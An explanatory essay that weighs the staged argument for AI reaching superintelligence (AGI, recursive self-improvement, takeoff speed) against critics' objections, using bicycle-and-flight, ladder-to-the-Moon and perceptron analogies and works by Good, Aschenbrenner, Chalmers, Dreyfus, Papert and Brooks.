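# The bicycle-to-flight analogy and the argument that AI will advance step by step to superintelligence

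## The argument in stages, and the objection to it

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Many people who expect it soon say it will come in stages. In their account, today's AI models improve until they match people at nearly every mental task, and the resulting systems then improve further, or improve themselves, until they far surpass people. Critics reply that the success of today's models gives no reason to expect the later stages, much as better bicycles give no reason to expect flight.

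Written out, the staged argument has three premises:

1. The AGI premise: general pre-trained models, improved along present lines, will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI).
2. The superintelligence premise: AGI can be improved, or can improve itself, until it becomes superintelligence.
3. The speed premise: the passage from AGI to superintelligence will be quick.

A general pre-trained model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It is a neural network, a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During pre-training, the network receives text, much of it from the internet, and guesses the next fragment of each passage. After each batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly so that those guesses would have been better. Over trillions of fragments, the network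 learns to reproduce grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but at that point it only continues documents.

Developers then make the network more useful by training it on examples of good answers, rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and rewarding correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as programming exercises. They also connect it to tools so it can search the web or run code. "Present lines" in the AGI premise covers all of this work as well as building larger models.

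AGI most often means AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a capable human can do, though definitions vary. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, ties the term to complex knowledge work, which is narrower. The definition matters because the superintelligence premise may hold without full AGI. A system that could do only AI research might be enough to start the process, while one that could do every office job except AI research would not be.

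Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reserves the term in *When AI builds itself* for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. It adds that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is "not inevitable". An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates. AI could help to build better AI for decades with each round adding less than the one before, so evidence of recursive self-improvement is not enough to show that an intelligence explosion will follow.

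### From Good to "Situational Awareness"

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines" and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes the passage and Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

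Good's forecast failed. His reasoning does not depend on the date, but it has a gap that later authors had to fill. His intelligence explosion starts from a machine that is already superintelligent in the modern sense. In that passage, Good does not explain how anyone would build the first one, or why a machine merely equal to people would get further with AI research than people do. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) guessed that the machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and that its designers would need to know more about the brain, or about thought, than anyone then did. Neural networks did become the leading method, though their developers have relied far more on scale than on any theory of the brain.

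In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff" and classified takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was improbable. Many later writers use "fast takeoff" more loosely, for any takeoff too short for society to respond. A ten-month takeoff is fast in that sense but moderate in Bostrom's, so two people who disagree about "fast takeoff" may only be using the term differently.

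The most influential recent version of the argument, the book-length essay "Situational Awareness" by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, ties the stages to particular models. Its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, published with the rest of the essay in June 2024, argues by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI increased the computing power it used for training by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000. Better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result by another factor of 10 to 100. Aschenbrenner multiplies the two factors to get the growth in "effective compute". He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, though he admits the comparison is imperfect.

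Aschenbrenner then extends these trends. Hardware and algorithms have each been adding about half an order of magnitude a year to effective compute. Models also improve through what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps, for instance by letting a model write out its reasoning or use tools. The chapter projects another 100,000-fold increase in effective compute in the four years to the end of 2027, and another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That jump could produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and Aschenbrenner writes that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

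If hardware and algorithms each improve by half an order of magnitude a year, the combined gain over four years is a factor of 10,000, which is short of the 100,000 the argument requires. Aschenbrenner's best guess for algorithms is a factor of 100, so hardware would have to supply a factor of 1,000. Aschenbrenner calls a hardware gain of that size plausible, and a factor of 100 "very likely". The supply of text is a harder problem. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and a large public crawl of the web holds only about 30 trillion after simple duplicates are removed. Training on the same text again helps for a while, but the benefit falls towards zero after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner concedes that "without something new here" the pre-training approach will run out, but expects the laboratories to find something new, perhaps through machine-generated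 data or reinforcement learning.

The straight-line forecast therefore assumes that inventions nobody had yet described would arrive on time. This assumption is defensible. Aschenbrenner argues that individual discoveries look random but their combined effect has been steady for a decade, and that pessimists have a poor record. For example, when researchers released MATH, a test of competition mathematics, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and the researchers doubted that scale alone could do much better. Within about a year the best score was 50%.

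The next chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, covers the later premises and fills the gap that Good left. Aschenbrenner argues that once one AGI exists, companies can run hundreds of millions of copies and set them to AI research, so his argument does not need a single machine that outthinks everyone. The copies' combined effort could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. *Situational Awareness Summarized* recounts that Aschenbrenner also grants that the work hardest to automate will slow the rest, but expects a delay of a few years at most.

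The two chapters rest on different kinds of support. Aschenbrenner's AGI premise assumes that a trend will continue, while his speed premise requires progress to become ten times faster, with a decade's worth in one year. The trend's past steadiness is not evidence that it will accelerate, so the speed premise needs a separate argument about what automated researchers could accomplish.

Speed is also different from discontinuity, which is a jump well above the earlier trend. A capability that doubles every three months grows 256-fold in two years without departing from its trend, and that may be far too fast for a legislature to keep up with. A discontinuity can be a single jump followed by years of ordinary progress. A critic who shows that technologies rarely jump has therefore not shown that takeoff will be slow. Aschenbrenner's scenario allows for both a jump and speed. If models become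 superhuman programmers before they become competent researchers, they will already be better than people at much of a researcher's job when they become competent at the rest.

### What the critics object to

In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, the essayist Freddie deBoer objects to the step where AI is supposed to start improving itself, which he calls "an entirely unproven leap". He argues that some sudden development would have to make self-improvement possible, lead to superintelligence, give the systems intentions of their own, and make them want to destroy humanity. Only the first two belong to the staged argument. The other two concern what a superintelligence would do, and a reader can reject both and still expect superintelligence to arrive.

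deBoer also objects that no computer scientist has equations proving that runaway AI must happen, and that the idea is too vague to test. The demand for a proof is too strict, since forecasts about technology never come with one. The complaint about vagueness has more force, and deBoer has since acted on it. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, reports that deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that the economy will stay basically normal through February 2029, with unemployment, wages and output among the measures, because terms like AGI let people move the goalposts. The bet can be settled, which is a real improvement. It does not quite test the staged argument, though. A superintelligence could exist for some time before it showed up in the unemployment figures, and ordinary automation could move those figures without one.

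Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had already broken the expectation into parts. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, finds five assumptions behind it, none with evidence in its favour:

- AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate.
- People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own.
- Human intelligence can exist in silicon.
- Intelligence can expand without limit.
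- A superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems.

Kelly rejects the idea of general-purpose intelligence, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and cannot be measured on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter. He also argues that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do most things worse than specialised systems. He notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

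Parts of this objection don't apply to the staged argument, which requires only that intelligence can go some way beyond the human level, even if it has a limit. Kelly anticipates this reply and asks what evidence shows that humans are not already at the maximum. He supplies some himself when he grants that calculators and search engines outdo people on some dimensions. Whether one system can outdo people on nearly all dimensions is an engineering question that experience with actual systems can help answer.

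Kelly's argument against "thinkism", the essay's term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back, has held up better. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and physicists need a collider to learn about new particles. Kelly argues that inventing a better mind likewise takes experiments, data, and trial and error as well as thought. Economists would call experiments a bottleneck, an input that limits progress however much the other inputs grow. This matters for the speed premise because hundreds of millions of automated researchers would still have to share a limited stock of computers to test their ideas.

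The current objection focuses on large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that scaling them "won't be nearly enough" and that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many key innovations away. AI laboratories answer that their models will find those innovations. Newport dismisses this as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s, but its age does not make it wrong. In the essay, he neither names the missing innovations nor explains why automated research could not supply them.

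Older criticism sometimes addresses a version of the argument that few people now need. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, also sets out the case in numbered premises, and mocks the premise that any AI, whatever its goals, will want to improve itself. The present version doesn't need that premise. Anthropic describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to its models because this speeds up the work, which can happen whether or not the models have drives.

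### Three charges that run together

Critics often switch between three complaints that call for different replies: that the conclusion does not follow, that a premise lacks evidence, and that believers are too confident.

The complaint about logic only slightly weakens the three-premise form. If general pre-trained models reach AGI and the passage to superintelligence is then quick, superintelligence follows. The weak point is the word "can" in the superintelligence premise. AGI might be improvable but remain unimproved because a government stopped the work or chips ran short, and the philosopher David Chalmers's version explicitly allows for such obstacles. Logic matters more in the case for each premise. Good argued that if a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this inference fails if each improvement is harder to find than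 the last.

DeBoer and Kelly mainly object that evidence is lacking, and such objections can go out of date. In 2017 Kelly could find no measure on which the performance of AI was growing exponentially. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites one from the research organisation METR, the length of the software tasks that leading systems complete half the time. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. The measure covers only software, not intelligence in general, but it is no longer accurate to say that there is no evidence for rapid progress.

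deBoer's complaint about confidence is that public discussion treats runaway AI as inevitable. Some prominent proponents are more careful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% or greater chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A critic of Clark has to explain why 60% is too high, not just point out that the step is unproven. The complaint applies better to Aschenbrenner's essay, which becomes more certain where the data run out. It calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", but says of the next stage that "AI progress won't stop at human-level".

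A step in the argument may be true even if it is unjustified, just as someone who guesses a coin toss without evidence is right half the time. The critics do not consistently separate unjustified claims from false ones. Newport refers to a fairy tale in the title but writes in the essay that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, which is a much weaker claim. Kelly calls superhuman AI a myth, then concedes that its probability is "greater than zero", though very low. That estimate needs support just as an estimate of "likely" would.

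One can also accept that AI will surpass human intelligence but doubt that it will do so soon. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, judged it "almost certain" that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence, but denied that this was near. Williams goes further and finds no decisive argument for scepticism. In Williams's view, the strongest objections show at most that AI will improve more slowly and unevenly than its enthusiasts expect, and do not undermine the claim that it is advancing towards superintelligence. If that is right, most of the disagreement is about the speed premise.

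### Which evidence bears on which premise

The AGI premise is the easiest to check against observation because the models already exist. It depends on whether their gains extend to tasks unlike the ones they trained on, and whether data and computing power will last. The bicycle analogy suggests looking for something more specific, a component that the goal requires and that more of the present method does not supply, as a wing is missing from a bicycle.

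The evidence for the superintelligence premise is less direct. It includes the fields in which machines have already passed the best people, the history of how human intelligence evolved, and philosophical analysis of whether a method that reaches the human level must be able to go beyond it. The speed premise depends on how strongly AI research feeds back on itself. Mathematical models of growth show which conditions would produce an explosion, measurements inside AI companies give some idea of whether those conditions hold, and the history of other technologies suggests how often progress has accelerated so sharply. Confidence in the whole argument should depend partly on the combined probability of its steps, which can be low even if each step is likely, and partly on how accurate forecasters have been so far.

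## Analogies with bicycles, ladders and flight

Over more than a century, bicycle makers added air-filled tyres, gears and lighter frames, which made bicycles faster and easier to ride. Flight needs lift, an upward force at least equal to the weight of the machine, and better wheels, gears and frames do not supply any. An accurate graph of bicycle speeds over that time would show a rising line, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that bicycles would eventually fly.

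Applied to AI, the bicycle stands for the general pre-trained model and flight stands for AGI or superintelligence. A critic who argues this way can accept all the evidence of progress, including that better models are useful, as better bicycles are, and that they may keep improving for decades. The critic denies only that this kind of improvement leads to AGI or superintelligence. This makes the objection stronger than deBoer's complaint that a step is unproven, which weakens as evidence comes in.

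### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made much the same point about AI in the 1960s, when he complained of a "first-step fallacy", which means treating early success as evidence that the same path reaches the final goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term, and Mitchell (2021) quotes his definition in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. According to Dreyfus, AI researchers believed they had been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI" ever since their first programs, so they counted any improvement as progress, however trivial. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

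Hubert Dreyfus later used the example of a climber who goes up a hill and expects to reach the sky by continuing to climb. He argued that anyone who calls something a first step has already assumed that the remaining steps exist. The climber does get closer to the sky, just as a monkey ten metres up a tree is ten metres closer to a Moon directly overhead. But height is the wrong measure of progress, because there is nothing to climb for the rest of the way.

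Mitchell, a computer scientist, lists systems that people greeted in this way, including IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Deep Blue's method, a very fast search through chess positions, did not lead to anything much more general, but GPT-3's method led directly to the models behind ChatGPT. A sceptic who dismissed both as first-step thinking would have been right about how far chess search would spread but wrong about language models, and could not have told the two cases apart from the form of the claim.

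### A threshold or a missing component

The physics of flight makes it possible to say exactly what the bicycle analogy takes for granted. The lift on a wing is

lift = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air (about 1.225 kg/m³ at sea level), v is the speed through the air, S is the area of the wing, and C is the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. A value of 1 is reasonable for a wing at low speed. A rider and machine with a combined mass of 100 kg weigh 981 newtons (N), so they leave the ground when the lift reaches 981 N.

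| Wing area | Speed | Lift | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m² | 10 m/s | 61 N | 6% |
| 1 m² | 20 m/s | 245 N | 25% |
| 1 m² | 30 m/s | 551 N | 56% |
| 1 m² | 40 m/s | 980 N | about 100% |
| 70 m² | 4.8 m/s | 988 N | about 100% |
| None | Any speed | 0 N | 0% |

With one square metre of wing, the bicycle stays on the ground at 10, 20 and 30 m/s and takes off at about 40 m/s (144 km/h), although only its speed has changed. With 70 m² of wing, the threshold falls to the pace of a leisurely cyclist. With no wing, the bicycle lacks a component that pedalling faster can't replace, because the wing area S is zero and so lift is zero at any speed.

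The bicycle analogy therefore assumes what is in dispute. An ordinary bicycle has no wing, but people disagree about whether today's AI lacks something comparable or only needs more of what it already has. In 2021, Mitchell wrote that researchers were still debating whether more network layers and training data could produce real understanding, or whether "something more fundamental is missing".

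At 30 m/s, a bicycle with a small wing and a bicycle without one are both still on the ground, so an observer who records only whether each is flying would put them in the same category. Weighing them as they passed would show that the wing was supporting more than half the first bicycle's weight. An observer can therefore sometimes detect an approaching threshold by measuring the right quantity. In AI, that would mean measuring general ability itself, for which there is no agreed scale.

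A threshold can also exist but take too much power to reach. Suppose that the air resistance on the machine is one-twentieth of its weight, or about 49 N. The power needed for level flight is resistance multiplied by speed, or roughly 1,960 watts at 40 m/s and 235 watts at 4.8 m/s. A fit cyclist can sustain a few hundred watts, which is too little to fly with the small wing. The machine would also need a propeller, because a bicycle moves by pushing against the road and loses its drive when it leaves the ground.

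AI could be in a similar position, with a method that would reach AGI in principle, but only at a scale nobody can afford. Dreyfus raised a similar possibility in the 1960s when he asked whether AI was like accelerating towards the speed of light, where each further gain in speed takes more energy than the last, or like climbing a tree to reach the Moon. He thought the difficulties of the time suggested it was like climbing the tree.

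### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Dreyfus argued both that early success was weak evidence and that a specific component was missing. He sorted intelligent activities into four kinds and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them, while major progress on the others would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, where Dreyfus also taught, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968).

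Papert's most useful objection is that Dreyfus asked yes-or-no questions about matters of degree. Asking whether computers can play chess comes close to assuming the answer, Papert argued, because "some computers can play chess to some degree". Dreyfus also ignored the size of the machines. Even if the failures of the 1960s showed that certain tasks were beyond the computers of the day, they left open whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. In the lift example, Dreyfus's mistake would be to conclude that a machine has no wing because it failed to take off at 10 m/s.

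Chess supported Papert's view, because what had looked like a missing component turned out to be a threshold. Dreyfus had argued that digital computers could not master chess because good players grasp the whole board instead of counting out moves. While one of Dreyfus's papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer, and Dreyfus lost. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by counting out moves much faster than earlier machines could.

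The memo was less accurate about AI as a whole. Papert insisted that the field was not stagnating, but five years later official reviews in Britain and the United States were so negative that funding fell sharply. According to Mitchell, the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s also failed. They could not handle new situations, because the experts who wrote the rules relied on common sense that they had never put into words. Computers now have far more than a million times the capacity they had then, but a question-answering program from the 1960s still could not hold an open-ended conversation on any of them. Open-ended conversation required a different method, in which networks learn from data instead of following rules that people write. Dreyfus was right that the programs he criticised lacked something essential, but wrong to think that digital computers could not supply it.

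Papert also distinguished four kinds of barrier that an AI project might face. A Turing Barrier is absolute, because no finite machine can do the task. A Theory Barrier is a gap in current knowledge, an Economic Barrier is a shortage of money or computing power, and a People Barrier is a shortage of talented researchers. Papert thought Dreyfus saw a Turing Barrier where there were mostly shortages of money and people. He also thought intelligence came from having a great deal of knowledge, so any truly intelligent system would have to be large, and the failure of small experiments revealed little. His view about size was a good guess, but he underestimated the Theory Barrier, since researchers first needed a way for machines to acquire that much knowledge without programmers entering it by hand.

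A year after the memo, Papert and his colleague Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a book that identified a component that really was missing. The perceptron was an early neural network. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above some cut-off t. Consider the task of answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on:

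- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t is at least 0.
- With only the first input on, the answer must be "yes", so the first weight is greater than t.
- With only the second input on, the answer must again be "yes", so the second weight is also greater than t.
- With both on, the total is then greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t. The perceptron answers "yes" when it should answer "no".

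Training can't fix this, because no choice of weights avoids it. Adding one layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem.

The perceptron is better evidence about AI than the bicycle is, because it shows that neural networks can lack a necessary component. It also shows what a convincing demonstration requires: a precise task, a precise description of the method, and a proof that the method cannot do the task. Nobody has proved anything similar about general ability in present-day models, and such a proof would make the bicycle analogy unnecessary. The perceptron also shows that the missing part may be small, since researchers added a layer and kept the rest of the idea.

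### How people learned to fly

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, worked out a flight analogy in more detail in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), a paper on the Loebner Prize, which was a yearly contest for programs that imitate human conversation. He imagined a similar prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the airfoil (the curved cross-section of a wing), so everyone else builds bigger springs for the next contest. Twenty-five years later, the head of the prize committee announces that the field has made little progress.

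The contest that prompted this was not much better. In 1991 the winning program made "whimsical conversation", so that its nonsense could pass for wit, and five of the ten judges ranked it as human. Many of its rivals' tricks dated back to ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's statements into questions. Shieber concluded that AI was where flight had been in the Renaissance. He thought the research that mattered would not improve scores in such a contest, and that success might come suddenly and unpredictably.

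This judgement has held up well. Programs that converse freely on almost any subject arrived about thirty years later, and they came from work on neural networks rather than improvements to ELIZA. One crucial part, a network design called the transformer, dates from 2017. Shieber's example is therefore a good reason to be wary of judging progress by a narrow contest. It also gives sceptics reason for caution, since the missing technology took decades to arrive rather than the four centuries that flight took.

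Shieber contrasts the imaginary prize with a real one, the £5,000 that the industrialist Henry Kremer offered in 1959 for the first human-powered flight around a half-mile figure-eight course. By then the basic science was complete, and winning took brilliant engineering but no new fundamental discovery. A team led by Paul MacCready won in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*, which Bryan Allen flew by pedalling. Like the 70 m² example above, the aircraft had a very large wing and flew very slowly. Human-powered flight had lacked a necessary component in 1492, but by 1959 it only needed to cross a threshold. Whether AI lacks a component likewise depends on the date, so an answer from 2017 or 2021 may no longer hold.

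Pedal-powered aircraft and the history of the aeroplane also complicate the slogan that bicycles will never fly. Wilbur and Orville Wright made and sold bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, and their trade paid for their experiments. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they expected from published tables. To check the tables, they mounted a spare wheel horizontally above the front of a bicycle, fixed a small curved wing and a flat plate to its rim, and pedalled hard to create a wind. The wheel turned towards whichever surface received the weaker push. The results made them distrust the tables, so they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many small wings. Their 1903 aeroplane used chains and sprockets to drive its propellers.

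Papert adds that earlier designers had tried to build aircraft that were stable by themselves, whereas the Wrights made theirs unstable enough for a pilot to steer. Spectators who timed the first flight at twelve seconds could not have seen this advance, but cyclists were used to a vehicle that stays upright only because its rider keeps correcting it.

The Wrights' bicycle business gave them money, tools, parts and their first test equipment, so bicycles did contribute to flight. But improving bicycles would not have produced an aeroplane. The Wrights still had to design a wing, and they learned how from experiments on wings. Today's AI models could likewise contribute to AGI even if they are not on the direct path to it. They bring in revenue that pays for research, and they can do some of the research themselves. The most important difference between the two cases is that a language model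 can propose and program an experiment on its own successor, whereas a bicycle could only carry the Wrights' test wing. Models may not find whatever is missing, but they can help with the search, contrary to the analogy's assumption that the vehicle contributes nothing to it.

### Brooks's Moon and Evans's Apollo

The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AI to aircraft in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, which he describes as a more sophisticated version of the story that longer and longer ladders will not reach the Moon. In his analogy, AI research from 1956 onwards produced balloons, tethered kites and gliders. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, then supplied the light and powerful engine that made aeroplanes possible. Brooks expects today's AI to change war, trade and everyday life as much as aeroplanes did. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to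 reaching the Moon, which no aeroplane can do however much its designers improve it. He thinks it will take the equivalent of rockets, which work on different principles.

Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. For planets of the same density, surface gravity is proportional to diameter. If the Earth were twice as wide, today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit, and at four times the width chemical rockets might never be enough. The difficulty rises steeply because a rocket has to lift its own fuel. Doubling the planet's width doubles the escape speed, which squares the required ratio of the rocket's fuelled mass to its empty mass, for example from ten to one to a hundred to one. Brooks points out that two centuries ago no one could have shown whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon.

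Brooks acknowledges that he started with his beliefs and looked for an analogy to fit them. He also says that in surveys of experts he usually gives far later dates for human-level AI than anyone else. The analogy illustrates his position clearly, but it is incomplete. We know that aeroplanes cannot reach the Moon because there is no air on the way, so ρ in the lift formula falls to zero and the lift does too. Brooks does not identify anything in AI that corresponds to running out of air. His claim that we have no idea what the technology of human-level intelligence will look like also makes it hard to support his claim that we can be sure present methods will not get there.

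In a further objection, a reader commenting below the essay argues that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, but there may be many useful systems between today's AI and human-level AI, each of which teaches researchers something about minds. The commenter prefers a comparison with chemistry. People once believed that only a vital force in living things could produce organic molecules, and chemists then learned to make them a few at a time. If AI develops in the same way, it will not require a single leap. The commenter concedes that useful intermediate products can also mislead people, since they may encourage them to keep building longer ladders.

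The technology analyst Benedict Evans makes a weaker claim than Brooks, which avoids the gap in Brooks's argument. In *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans answers "Maybe, yes!" to the question of whether the models will get there, and contrasts AI with the Apollo Moon programme. Apollo's engineers had theories of gravity and rockets, so they knew how far they had to go and what would happen if they made a rocket 25% bigger. AI has no equivalent theory. Evans writes that we don't know why large language models work so well, how big they can get, or how far they have to go, and that we can't plot people and ChatGPT on one chart to see when the lines will meet.

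Without a theory, Aschenbrenner cannot know that another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 will produce an automated researcher, and Brooks cannot know that it won't. The attempt could still succeed without one. Evans mentions the suggestion that AI is in an empirical stage, in which people build things first and explain them later, as Galileo's observations came before Newton's laws. The Wrights are a closer example. They were able to fly before anyone could reliably calculate a wing's lift from its shape, because they could measure the lift. But they knew how much lift they needed, and AI researchers have no such figure for general intelligence.

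### How long a missing component would take to find

The bicycle analogy does not by itself show that superintelligence is far away, though people often take it that way. Even if something is missing, it might be discovered soon. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example. Critics used to say that language models think in a single pass and cannot carry out long chains of reasoning. Developers then trained models to write out, review and extend such chains. The supplement grants that it is unclear whether language models can go all the way to superintelligence, but argues that the field is good at overcoming obstacles and inventing new approaches. The example is fair, but it proves only that developers could fix that particular fault.

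*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how soon the next great advance in AI might come. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a situation will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, if t years have passed since the last great advance, the chance that the next one arrives within x years is x/(t + x). With t = 16, the chance reaches one half after 16 years and one quarter after a little over 5. The essay gives a 25% chance of another advance as big as large language models within about three years, and of one as big as deep learning within about five. On this reasoning, even someone who is sure that AGI needs a new breakthrough should take seriously the chance of one in the next few years.

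The calculation is a useful check on the idea that if something is missing, AGI must be decades away. But it is very rough, because its only information about AI is the date of the last advance, and the same figures leave a 75% chance that the wait is longer than five years. It also covers only one breakthrough. Newport thinks that many are needed, and Brooks's point about unknown gravity implies that nobody can count them. If AGI needs two or three more advances, and each has to build on the one before, the chance of getting them all within five years is much smaller than a quarter.

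Whether scaling has begun to fail is itself disputed. The news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that larger models have kept improving, and that there is little hard evidence that this will soon stop. It attributes the doubts to "just a hunch" that such a crude strategy could not create superintelligence. The hunch may be correct, and some researchers are backing it with a great deal of money, but a method's crudeness is a poor sign of what it lacks. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching through possible moves, a cruder method than a grandmaster's judgement.

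### What an analogy can prove

Bicycles improved steadily and did not fly. This one counterexample is enough to show that steady improvement in a technology does not guarantee that it will reach some distant goal, even if people keep improving it. Anyone who defends the AGI premise by pointing to a rising trend also has to give a reason to think the trend leads to AGI. Aschenbrenner's straight-line forecast is open to this objection because his line measures effective compute, and he needs a separate argument that enough of it produces general ability.

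The counterexample cannot show that the conclusion is false for AI, because the same form of inference sometimes leads to the truth. In December 1903 an aeroplane flew for twelve seconds, and in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic without stopping. A sceptic in 1903 could have said that the short flight was no more a step towards crossing the Atlantic than climbing a tree was a step towards the Moon. But the aeroplanes of 1903 already had wings, propellers and a means of control, and mostly needed stronger engines, better structures and more fuel. Deciding which comparison fits AI requires evidence about AI itself.

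A critic can strengthen the bicycle argument by specifying what present AI lacks, as a bicycle lacks wings. The critic would need to describe an ability that AGI requires, explain why present methods cannot produce it, and say what result would prove the diagnosis wrong. Dreyfus did some of this, so his claim about chess could be shown to be wrong. Mitchell, following him, names common sense, and other critics have proposed other candidates. Each time developers overcome a limitation that a critic had called fundamental, the general claim that something must be missing loses a little support, but its defenders can keep making it indefinitely if they never commit themselves to a particular component.

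All these comparisons bear mainly on the premise that AGI will arrive. Brooks compares human-level intelligence to the Moon, and bicycles stand for machines that have not left the ground. If AGI arrived, it would be like a machine that already flies, and a sceptic about superintelligence would need to explain why it could not fly higher. One possible explanation is that a method that matches human abilities by learning from human work might run short of material above the human level, much as air thins with altitude. In Chalmers's terms, such a method would not be "extendible", meaning that people could not improve it to produce more intelligent systems. This objection is different from the one about bicycles and needs its own evidence.

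## Whether each step follows from the last

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the staged argument so explicitly that anyone who rejects its conclusion can see which premise they have to deny. He uses three terms. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

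1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers's argument is valid. If AI arrives, premise 2 implies AI+, and premise 3 then implies AI++, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still reject the one-year takeoff that Aschenbrenner describes.

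A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples include nuclear war, a lack of interest, and deliberate prevention. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that the clause about defeaters excused any possible obstacle. That may be fair to the talk, but the published paper defines all of these terms. If AI+ systems proved unable to design anything better than themselves, premise 3 would be false despite the clause. The definition is vague about resource shortages, which Chalmers admits could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there.

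### Extendible methods

Chalmers gives two main arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. These are good reasons to think human-level AI is possible, but they do not favour pre-trained models over any other method, so they support something weaker than the AGI premise. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

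Premise 2 depends on whether people build the first AI with an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If they do, AI+ follows by definition. Some methods are not extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately only yields a more accurate copy of the same brain. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer.

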